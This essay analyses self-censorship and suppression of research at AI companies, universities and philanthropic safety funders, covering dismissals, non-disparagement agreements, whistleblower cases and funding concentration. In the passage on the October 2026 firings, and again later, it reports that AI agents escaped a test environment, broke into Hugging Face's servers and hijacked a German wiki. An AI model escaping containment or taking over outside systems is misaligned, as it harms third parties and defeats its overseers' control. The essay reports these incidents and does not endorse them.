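The best-known case from the same year involved Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team. She and several colleagues had written a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it. She set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation, but Gebru says the company fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant work and was submitted for review only a day before the deadline. The paper came out in 2021. Gebru refused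 to give way, so she did not censor herself, but it is harder to know what her colleagues decided to leave out of their own papers afterwards.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, had made internal review stricter and imposed a six-month wait on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Current and former researchers complained that it had become reluctant to release work that would help competitors or that made its Gemini models compare badly with theirs. Unlike a delay to protect an invention, a delay to protect Gemini's reputation would depend on a paper's results.

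In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that legal privilege did not protect communications in which Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to remove or alter parts of their work on harm to teenagers to limit the company's liability. The case concerned social media, not AI models. Meta called these routine lawyer-client conversations and said that nobody had deleted any findings. The ruling is better evidence than an anonymous interview, because the judge had documents to examine. It shows only what the lawyers advised, but a researcher who has received such advice once may leave similar material out of her next report without being asked.

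### Shares in exchange for silence

From at least 2019 until 2024, OpenAI also pressed departing employees, including researchers, to sign agreements with very broad bans on disclosure and disparagement, or else lose shares they had already earned (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). The ban on criticising OpenAI had no end date and covered even criticism based on public facts. Employees had sixty days to sign after leaving, and the company could also bar former employees from the only events at which they could sell their shares.

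Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. The equity he stood to lose made up 85% of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI Exodus*. When the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce them. The Information reports that OpenAI has since removed the policy.

A former employee who signed and then kept a sound criticism to herself was responding to an explicit threat, so her self-censorship was not anticipatory. It might not be self-censorship under Elford's definition, which requires a reasonable alternative, since losing most of the family's savings is hardly a reasonable one. Because of the agreements, the silence of former OpenAI staff before 2024 is not evidence that they had no complaints.

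A few weeks after the apology, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about serious risks. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough and that some of them feared retaliation. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* printed the text. Thirteen people signed, and all four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests they expected a penalty.

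### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, and they later said the dismissals had frightened their colleagues. In July, the company had disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It gave two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, six days inside the company to investigate. Two of the fired researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's side of the investigation. The third, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead a programme on how to demonstrate that AI systems are safe.

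Each gives a different account of what the company told them. Korbak says he was told verbally, without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although he was the technical contact for METR and "talking to METR was my job" (Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni says he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang was accused of reading an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruitment and had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

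OpenAI says that all three broke clear rules on sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In a statement quoted by ABC News, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether it punished misconduct, punished openness, or used misconduct as a pretext for punishing openness.

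The three wrote to OpenAI's safety committees that the company's handling of their dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak" (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). This claim of a chilling effect is second-hand. The letter does not quote any colleague or give the number who are afraid, and its writers have an interest in showing that their dismissal did harm. They also describe colleagues' fear of speaking more than actual silence.

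Their explanation for the fear is plausible even if OpenAI is right about the misconduct. They say that the company was still writing its rules for the investigation while the work went on, and that staff cannot know what is allowed if conduct that was normal in September is a reason for dismissal in October. Scientists who had to guess which words NIH would accept in 2025 were in much the same position. When a rule is vague and people can lose their jobs for breaking it, the safest course is to tell outsiders less than it allows. OpenAI could reduce the guesswork by publishing clear rules for working with outside groups, as the letter asks. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

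In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI explained that California protects employees who report wrongdoing to the authorities or within their own company, but not those who go to the press or to a private organisation such as METR. Bullock thought the law probably shouldn't protect those outside disclosures. An employee who is unsure whether an outside conversation is authorised therefore has good reason to avoid it.

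### Twenty-two whistleblower cases

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit founded in Berlin, has made the broadest attempt to look beyond individual cases. It identified more than 70 cases in which insiders raised concerns at AI and technology companies, and had published summaries of 22 by March 2026. Six involve named people, including Gebru and Kokotajlo. The other sixteen rely on anonymous sources and date from March 2025 to February 2026.

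Few of the named cases are about withheld research. One concerns Tesla's driver-assistance software, and another concerns violent pictures from a Microsoft image generator. AIWI took its information from public reports and asked the whistleblowers to check the summaries, but it did not contact the companies. In its overview, AIWI states as fact that OpenAI suppressed internal research on AI's negative economic effects. This claim presumably comes from Wired's report, so treating the two as separate evidence would count the same four sources twice.

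The summaries cannot show how common suppression is, let alone self-censorship. A case enters the collection only if an employee has something to report, decides to speak, and attracts enough attention for AIWI to find it. Leaving aside the last step, the number of cases from a company is roughly

cases = researchers × share with something to report × share of those who speak out.

The table applies this to two imaginary companies.

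| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share whose work the company has suppressed | 10% | 40% |
| Share of those who speak out | 6% | 1% |
| Known cases | 6 | 4 |

In the hypothetical example, Company B suppresses four times as much research as Company A but produces fewer cases because its staff are more frightened. A company where everyone was too scared to talk would produce none. The real collection includes six anonymous cases from OpenAI and five from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but these numbers also depend on how many people each company employs and how closely journalists follow it.

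Whistleblower cases are also a poor source of evidence about silence, because they involve only people who spoke up. AIWI reports that every named case had some effect on the company, but it relied on public information, and a complaint that led nowhere is less likely to have become public. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), which covers fifteen industries between 1978 and 2020, has the same limit. Its findings support financial rewards, legal protection and anonymous reporting as ways to encourage whistleblowers, but they cannot be used to estimate how many employees saw the same problems and kept quiet.

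AIWI's interviews with current and former employees come closer to anticipatory self-censorship. Many did not know, understand or trust their companies' systems for reporting concerns, according to its appeal *Call on AI Companies*. One said it felt "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly", and seems to have expected that merely asking would look bad. But this is one insider's remark, and the interviews do not show how common these problems are across the workforce.

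AIWI and Coventry University have opened a survey that could provide better evidence. It is open to any employee of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI or xAI, and its topics include barriers to speaking up. AIWI has promised a report, but no results seem to be out yet. Participants select themselves, so the results will not show how common self-censorship is either. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI will try to screen out impostors with questions that only insiders could answer.

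Some employees may not trust the promise of anonymity. The survey's web page says that it collects no metadata, but also that AIWI monitors "metadata on survey completion" to detect false responses. The two statements may refer to different kinds of data, but a nervous engineer might still decide not to respond, especially since AIWI's overview of its cases mentions reports that OpenAI built a tool to identify which employees had access to leaked information.

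Researchers at the University of Manchester have also studied AI engineers and concluded that the engineers recognise ethical risks but workplace culture stops them from acting (University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*). They plan to test this in a larger survey. Not acting on a risk is broader than hiding a finding, because it includes cases where engineers raised a problem and were ignored.

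### Employees who criticise and companies that publish bad news

AI company staff criticise their employers in public more readily than the government scientists in Canada or Australia seem to. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. According to the three dismissed researchers, 394 of them worked at OpenAI. Signing with hundreds of colleagues is safer than speaking alone, because a company can hardly dismiss them all at once, but the signatories still put their names to a view that could cost their employers a great deal of money.

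In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superhuman AI. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Coxon complained about the company's conduct, but he is not reported to have said that Anthropic blocked his research. The Anthropic case in AIWI's overview concerns government use of the company's AI, not a blocked paper.

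Coxon, like Cunningham, voiced his criticism as he was leaving. So did Miles Brundage, who led an OpenAI team preparing for AI that can match human abilities. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that so many people now reviewed OpenAI's publications that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. He thought it reasonable for a company to set some limits, and had helped write OpenAI's, but they had become too much for him. He also left because he wanted to be more independent and to work on problems that affect the whole industry. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team and moving its economic researchers elsewhere.

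Brundage's account is stronger evidence than the anonymous ones because he gave it under his own name and acknowledged the company's side of the argument. But he described constraints on publication and did not say that he had dropped a topic to avoid trouble. People who criticize a company as they leave may have held back while they had a job to lose. A simpler explanation is that they left because they had become unhappy, and said why when they went.

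Companies also publish unflattering findings. Saunders points to two from Anthropic. One study found that some users of its chatbot Claude had let it make personal decisions for them and later regretted it. In an experiment, junior engineers who used Claude's coding tool were not much faster than those who didn't, and tests showed they understood the work less well. If Sun's sources are right, an economist at OpenAI with similar findings might not have been able to publish them. But Saunders also notes that publishing bad results is part of Anthropic's brand, so the company may lose less by doing so than a competitor would.

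A company that publishes unfavourable findings does not suppress everything, but measuring how much it suppresses would require a list of all the studies its researchers started or proposed, including unpublished ones. Even disclosures about safety can depend on outside pressure. According to Nolan, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents, but it reportedly knew for months that agents had hijacked a German wiki and disclosed this only after independent researchers had found out.

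Formal policies on raising concerns are a further sign of openness, though a weaker one. In July 2025 only OpenAI, of six leading companies, had a public whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025). AIWI says OpenAI published the policy only after the outcry over the company's non-disparagement agreements. The Information reports that one company, which it does not name, responded to AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Four companies later told the Future of Life Institute that they protect employees who report a concern in good faith, even if those employees cannot be certain that anyone broke a rule, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

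These are the companies' own descriptions, and a policy does little for an employee who does not trust it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the complaint. The whistleblowing policies also deal mainly with misconduct and danger, so they would not help an economist who wants to publish an embarrassing but harmless fact about who uses ChatGPT.

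### Security, trade secrets and convenient secrecy

AI companies have some good reasons to keep research private. A paper that explains how to remove a model's safeguards could help criminals, and one that describes a new training method could give competitors the result of years of work. Studies of what people ask a chatbot can expose users' private lives. Nolan notes that, according to Bloomberg, some of the information in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals concerned the design of its infrastructure. Few people would expect a company to let employees share such information as they saw fit.

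Leaving out such details because they are dangerous, or because a contract forbids publishing them, is not anticipatory self-censorship. Cases are harder to classify when a good reason for secrecy also applies to an unwelcome result.

One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the company would have withheld the study if the results had been different. In the case of the environmental research that Lehane is said to have stopped, detailed figures on electricity use might reveal the size and efficiency of OpenAI's data centres, which competitors would like to know. That would justify withholding the details whether the total was high or low, but not withholding a rounded total only because it was high. A company could commit itself to one standard by having reviewers assess a study's risks before anyone knows the results, and by recording their reasons. Its researchers would then have less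 to guess about, and outsiders who saw the record could check whether the company applied the same standard to good news and bad.

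## Academics who depend on AI companies for money, data or computing

A professor who studies ChatGPT can publish without OpenAI's approval, unlike an economist who works there. But she may still need the company's money, its computers or its records of how people use the product, and she may hope that it will hire her students. Any of these could give her a reason to avoid a question that would annoy the company. Nobody seems to have measured how many academics avoid questions for such reasons. Existing surveys cover obstacles, threats and opinions, and studies of published papers cannot show what researchers left out.

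### What a researcher could lose

A professor who offends a company that funds her may lose her next grant, and with it a doctoral student's salary. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. About 10% acknowledged company funding, 51% acknowledged only other funders, mostly public bodies, and the rest named no funder. The 10% is probably too low, because authors sometimes forget to acknowledge a funder. It also excludes older ties, which *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) included by counting computer scientists who had ever worked for a large technology company or received money from one. Gnewuch and Ruas cite earlier work in which 59% of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to such companies.

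Computing credits are vouchers for a company's cloud computers or AI models. Companies present them as a way to open AI research to scientists who could not otherwise afford it. If the company doesn't renew them, the researcher may be unable to finish an experiment or repeat it for a reviewer. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, studied 104,226 scientific papers that cite AI models. Only 940 acknowledged credits, but these papers were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download. One possible reason is that credits work only on the company's own platform. But the finding is fragile. Controlling for model size halves the difference, and among papers whose authors' countries are known, it shrinks to 1.1 points and could be due to chance.

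Companies can also cut off access to data. In *How to Defend Independent Technology Research from Corporate and Political Opposition*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), Brandi Geurkink recalls that Facebook closed the accounts of two New York University researchers who were studying its advertising and sent them a legal threat. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. It suggests that researchers who fear losing official access may also hesitate to publish findings from data they have "scraped", or copied automatically from public pages. That would be self-censorship, but the paper describes no case of it. People who test AI models from outside the companies also depend on access, and *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation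 and Red Teaming* (2024) called for legal and technical protection for them.

The prospect of a future job may influence even academics who receive nothing from a company now. Gnewuch and Ruas cite a finding that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions move to industry. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Most prioritized pay, location and workplace culture over ethical issues when looking for work. One respondent said they would take "an internship from Satan" to avoid homelessness. The sample is small, and the questions were about job applications, not research. Still, a student this anxious about finding work has a reason not to write a thesis that embarrasses likely employers, and a funding acknowledgement would not reveal that motive.

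Academics who write papers with company researchers can gain engineering knowledge that they may not be able to buy. But a joint paper may have to pass the company's review, and the academic could lose both the paper and the collaborator. This form of dependence seems to be shrinking. Among the computer science papers that Trišović and Sivaloganathan studied, the share with a company author fell from 19.2% in 2018–2022 to 9.1% in 2023–2025.

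### Surveys of technology researchers

X ended free academic access to its data in 2023, and that July it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published critical reports about it. In September the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members include academics, journalists and non-profit staff, surveyed 167 researchers at the request of Reuters. Respondents reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to another platform, according to Dang's Reuters article.

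Of the 167 respondents, 104 also named possible legal action as a concern. Tech Policy Press' *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action* later stated that most researchers had dropped or changed their studies because they feared being sued. But Dang reports that most respondents blamed the loss of data access for cancelled or paused work. Stopping work because the data are unavailable is not self-censorship, even if the researcher also worries about legal action.

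One respondent, who was studying how people discuss rape on X, moved the study to another platform because of the legal risk and doubts about the quality of the data. The decision seems to have been made partly out of fear, and because X had already sued a critic, that part was a chilling effect. Josephine Lukito, who helped run the survey, described such an effect among critics of X in CJR's *Q&A* (2023), but the published results do not include a count of people who held back. The sample was self-selected because the Coalition recruited respondents through its own members and academic mailing lists.

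The Coalition's larger report, *The State of Independent Technology Research 2025*, draws on interviews, surveys and case studies. Rebekah Tromble, the social scientist who quietly started a support programme for researchers in February 2025, co-founded the Coalition and announced the report on the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR). The table shows the main figures from AoIR's *New CITR report on The State of Independent Technology Research*.

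| What researchers reported | Share | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers to the data they need | 60% | Obstacles, some of which may be suppression |
| Funding as their most significant challenge | 85% | A shortage of money |
| Safety or security threats | Nearly 70% | Personal or professional risks from other people |

These figures don't measure self-censorship, because they cover what researchers faced, not what they held back. The announcement also says that many researchers must choose between independence and "financial survival", which is more relevant, but it doesn't give a number or report what they chose.

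The figures probably overstate how common these problems are among technology researchers in general. The summary on the Social Science Research Council's *The State of Independent Technology Research 2025* page describes the report as "woven from the voices of Coalition members", and people who have been attacked have more reason to join a body that defends researchers. *Independent tech researchers are under pressure*, a summary by CAAD, which campaigns against climate disinformation, gives the number of participants as nearly 500 in 45 countries. That total includes people who gave interviews or supplied case studies, so the percentages may be based on fewer people. The 70% also does not measure the share of AI academics whom companies have threatened, because many participants study social media and some of the threats come from politicians.

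A much larger survey from University College London, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on AI. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people chosen at random from those who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024. The reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the questionnaire. The team analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. Among these respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and the rest in industry or the public sector.

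Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers to many questions. For example, 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers thought that companies should train models on text and images only with the creator's explicit permission. Industry researchers were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. When asked for their biggest worry, more of them named hype (7% against 4% of academics) and jobs (9% against 7%). About 2% of academics named the environment, but almost nobody in industry did.

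This last result is weak evidence for the claim that OpenAI stopped research on AI's environmental impact. Even if industry researchers had named the environment as often as academics, there would have been fewer than 20 such answers. People who worry a lot about energy use may also avoid working for AI companies, and someone who put jobs first may have been worried about the environment too.

The paper reports no questions about whether respondents were afraid to speak or had withheld anything. A majority agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research, so many academics will criticise the industry in a questionnaire. They may or may not do so under their own names in a paper about a company that funds them.

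### How companies can shape research without frightening anyone

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that technology companies can distort what the public knows about their products even if every academic is honest and brave. Regulators need evidence of harm before they act, and the companies hold most of the data that could provide it. A company can publish its favourable findings and keep the others private. It can also influence universities by funding scientists whose methods or views already suit it, without interfering in their work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection".

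Company funding can skew research even if no scientist changes a conclusion or avoids a topic. Suppose 100 researchers study whether an app harms teenagers, and each publishes one paper a year. Half ask teenagers to give up the app for a few weeks, which rarely reveals any harm. The other half follow teenagers for years and often find some. The app's maker then gives grants to 25 researchers in the first group, which lets each of them publish three papers a year. The first group now publishes 100 papers a year and the second still publishes 50, so two-thirds of the papers use the method that rarely finds harm, up from half. The 25 may also win promotion and become the editors and reviewers who judge other researchers' work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say something similar happened in heart research, where drug companies supported scientists whose methods tended to show that certain drugs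 were safe.

A company that controls access to data can make the same kind of selection. For a study of the 2020 US election, Meta worked with two academics who already had ties to the company. They could choose their team only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. The study's independent observer called this "independence by permission". An academic who hoped to join the next project would have had reason to stay on good terms with Meta, but selection could have produced an agreeable team even if nobody was thinking about future projects.

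Some of the supporting evidence can be read in other ways. In the election study, people who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. The team treated this as statistically insignificant after correcting for the number of outcomes it had tested. Meta's own researchers had used a much looser standard when reporting benefits to well-being. The contrast is awkward for Meta, but the correction is normal practice, and the academics had good reason to apply it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also note that Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand people who received its funding or fellowships, while a database search found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledge the company. They infer that many recipients fail to disclose the money, but comparing people with papers cannot show how many.

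They do report individual failures to disclose, which they attribute to lax habits rather than deceit. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives an example from AI, a policy article that did not mention the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. One of the five was a vice-president at Meta.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't want universities to cut all ties with companies. Collaboration can give academics data they could not get elsewhere and help turn their findings into better products. They ask for stricter disclosure, independent ethical review of company experiments and more weight for research done without company help. Most of their evidence comes from social media, tobacco and medicine, so it is better evidence of how companies could influence AI research than of how much they do.

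### Small grants for research on AI harms

In December 2025 OpenAI offered up to $2 million for outside research on AI safety and well-being, in grants of $5,000 to $100,000. In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025) accused the company of buying the appearance of science. They compared its grants with the US National Institute of Mental Health's median research project grant in 2024, which was $642,918. They also criticized OpenAI for withholding its records of how people use ChatGPT, which they said scientists needed most. Matias helped found the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, and both study technology's effects on people.

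Their central claim is that underfunded studies "inevitably produce inconclusive results", which companies can use to suggest that the science is unsettled. The arithmetic partly supports this. The margin of error in a survey or trial shrinks with the square root of the number of participants. If money buys participants in proportion, a $100,000 study will have about two and a half times the margin of error of a study funded by the median federal grant, and a $5,000 study about eleven times. A harm that the federally funded study would detect could easily look like noise in the smaller ones.

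"Inevitably" is too strong, though. A team can cheaply test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a simulated user in distress, and may get a clear result. A small grant can pay for a pilot study that helps win a larger grant, and several small studies can be combined if they measure the same outcome. A grantee could reasonably say that $50,000 for a well-chosen question is better than nothing. Matias and Epps themselves call some of OpenAI's research ideas good and its scientific advisers credible. The refusal to share usage records is harder to defend on these grounds, although the records contain private conversations and any access would need safeguards.

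Taking a company's money can also make the people a scientist wants to study distrust her. Matias and Epps found in their own research that grieving families who blame a technology company for a death refuse to talk to scientists who take its money. They add that courts and policymakers will question the integrity of anyone with such funding. A psychologist who accepts OpenAI's grant may therefore lose standing, as Gillison did after her Coca-Cola grant. If she refuses the money for that reason, she is censoring herself only if she also gives up the research question.

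Matias and Epps do not accuse grantees of softening their findings. As a remedy, they propose that AI companies spend 3% to 5% of their annual research budgets on independent safety science, the same share that the Human Genome Project spent on ethical and social questions from 1990. This would pay for larger studies, but who chose the recipients would matter as much as the amount, because a company that picked them itself could still practise industrial selection.

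### What publication patterns can reveal

If company money made academics cautious, the effect might show up in what they publish. Gnewuch and Ruas compared conference papers with different kinds of funding.

| | Company funding | Other funding | No acknowledged funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 2018–2022 | 4,801 | 25,190 | 19,820 |
| Median citations | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| Share of references to the ten most-cited fields | 77% | 75% | 72% |
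| Average age of the work cited | 4.79 years | 4.92 years | 5.03 years |

The difference in citations is large, but the other two are small. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of the rest. These shares match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. Company-funded papers have an h5-index of 570, which means that 570 of them from the five years have at least 570 citations each. The cutoff for a high citation impact is therefore 570 citations for company-funded papers, 893 for papers with other funding and 380 for the rest, so the three shares are not comparable and the medians are a safer guide.

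Funding also explains little about any single paper. Gnewuch and Ruas found a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, which means that funding accounts for less than 2% of the variation (the square of the correlation), not the 13.3% they report. They call company-funded research insular because it cites other company-funded work more than average, but the same tendency was even stronger in the two other groups.

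Companies may give money to laboratories that were already successful, which would raise the citation counts of company-funded papers without changing anybody's behaviour. They also supply computers, datasets and software that make some projects possible and that other scientists then cite. Company-funded papers cite more linguistics, while papers with public or non-profit funding cite more theoretical work. Researchers' interests could explain this difference, since those who enjoy building language models will tend to seek money from companies that build them. Caution might also contribute, but it would be hidden in categories this broad, because a paper that exposes a chatbot's failures and one that advertises its strengths could both count as linguistics.

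The data also end in 2022, before most academics had reason to study ChatGPT. A better test would compare academics who won a company grant with those who narrowly missed the same grant, since the two groups should have been similar beforehand. Researchers could count how often each group later published unfavourable results about the funder's models and about competitors' models. Free credits should lead the winners to test the funder's models more. If the winners still criticised those models less often than the unsuccessful applicants did, but criticised competitors' models just as often, differences in resources or research interests would be poor explanations for the gap.

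## AI safety researchers who depend on a few philanthropic funders

Many researchers who study how AI could cause a catastrophe work at non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research, where no AI company can edit their papers. Their salaries come mostly from a small group of wealthy donors. Since 2021, people in the field have repeatedly said that colleagues keep criticism to themselves for fear of offending these donors. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is, and most of the evidence comes from forum posts.

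### Where the money comes from

A *safety funder* is a philanthropic body that pays for research on the risks of AI. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The figures below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund is itself one of the nine smaller funders in the table.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
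|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million |
| Nine smaller funders | $62 million | $338 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million |

On these figures, Coefficient gave 72% of the money in 2025 and will give 54% in 2026. Both shares are rough because Coefficient's totals include work on other catastrophic risks, some money appears in two rows, and two of the smaller funders have no figure for 2025. Counting only the grants from Coefficient's AI fund lowers its 2025 share to 67%.

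Several of these funders get money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, so a researcher who fell out with him would have fewer alternatives than the table suggests. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of Coefficient's money. He is also paying for $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and he contributed to the first round of Lightcone Commons, another of the newer funders.

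Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that the best test of concentration is how much grantees rely on one funder. Many of Coefficient's grantees, he writes, could not find another majority funder if it stopped funding them. He has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Lewars advises donors for a living and admits a conflict of interest. He also works across several causes, so the meetings may not have been about AI. Asking this is normal planning for any organisation with one main funder. It leads to self-censorship only if the organisation drops a sound criticism or project because of the answer it expects.

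### Ties to the AI companies

Some of the donors' money comes from the companies whose products their grantees study. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and served as a non-voting observer on its board. The newspaper expected his stake to be worth billions when the company went public on 19 November 2026. It also reported that he worries AI is advancing too quickly for society to control. The OpenAI Foundation, which may be the second-largest safety funder in 2026, owns a large part of OpenAI.

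Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). That is about sixty times what all the funders in the table together expect to give in 2026, although the founders may spread it over many years and causes. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the field's next wave of money depended on AI companies going public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, SFF's original donor, already have much of their wealth tied to AI. Safety researchers may therefore have an indirect interest in the success of companies they think are dangerous.

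Funders also have personal ties to people who work in AI. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and has since left, is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who became head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. According to the article, researchers in the field often have friends, partners and former colleagues at the AI companies, though its sources generally thought that people handled these ties in good faith. The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

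Some organisations try to limit these conflicts of interest. Coefficient said in October 2026 that by default it would give away its equity in any AI company it invested in, so that its policy grants would not depend on a financial interest. Astralis, one of the smaller funders, accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. But a grantee who wants to criticise Anthropic may still hesitate because the man who pays for her work helped to launch the company.

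### The "Democratising Risk" dispute

In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk released "Democratising Risk", a paper about how scholars study threats to humanity's survival. They argued that one approach, which they called techno-utopian, dominated the field, and that the field needed more diverse views. Many of the people and funders they criticised belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

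Cremer and Kemp then wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop the paper before publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. According to Cremer and Kemp, these scholars told them privately that criticising the movement's central figures could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp did not name the scholars, to protect their privacy, so outsiders cannot check what the scholars said. They also wrote that they did not know whether the fear was justified.

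A commenter who was about to start work at Open Philanthropy replied that the senior scholars feared a penalty that did not exist. The funder had regularly given Cremer's institute grants, and the commenter could not imagine it cutting off dozens of researchers over one paper. It apparently had not funded Kemp's centre for years, if ever, so it had no grant to withdraw. The commenter had also spent a lot of time looking for proof that funders punished critics and had found only vague accusations.

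The reply makes the fear less plausible, but the institute's grants are weaker evidence than they seem. Open Philanthropy made its two major grants to the institute in 2017 and 2018, before the paper came out, and Oxford reportedly stopped the institute from raising money in 2020. Its later finances are therefore not evidence of whether the paper did any harm. A funder could also keep supporting an institute while declining to fund one of its members.

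One of the paper's two authors agreed with much of the reply. Both had asked the senior scholars for evidence and found their reasons unconvincing, and this author's experience of Open Philanthropy suggested that it would not retaliate. But the scholars had influence over junior researchers' jobs and funding, and they had acted as if the danger were real. Junior researchers might therefore learn to keep quiet even if Open Philanthropy behaved perfectly well.

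If the account is accurate, the senior scholars tried to suppress the paper because they expected a funder to react badly. Cremer and Kemp published it anyway, so they did not censor themselves. Some of the scholars' objections may also have been ordinary criticism, and some scholars may have mentioned money because it is easier to tell a colleague that a paper will upset a funder than that it is bad.

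### How a mistaken fear keeps people quiet

A researcher decides whether to speak on the basis of the penalty she expects, whether or not the funder would impose it. Let p be the probability she gives to losing the funder's support, L the cost to her if that happens, and b what she personally gains by publishing the criticism. If she considers only her own interests, she will stay silent when

p × L > b.

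Suppose a researcher would lose $300,000, or three years' pay, if she lost her funder, and that publishing a criticism is worth $2,000 to her. If she puts the risk at 3%, her expected loss is $9,000, so she says nothing. If the true risk is 0.5%, her expected loss is only $1,500, and she would have published had she known. A critic's own benefit is usually small because most of the benefit of good criticism goes to other people. Concentrated funding makes the potential loss large, because someone who loses the main funder may have to leave the field.

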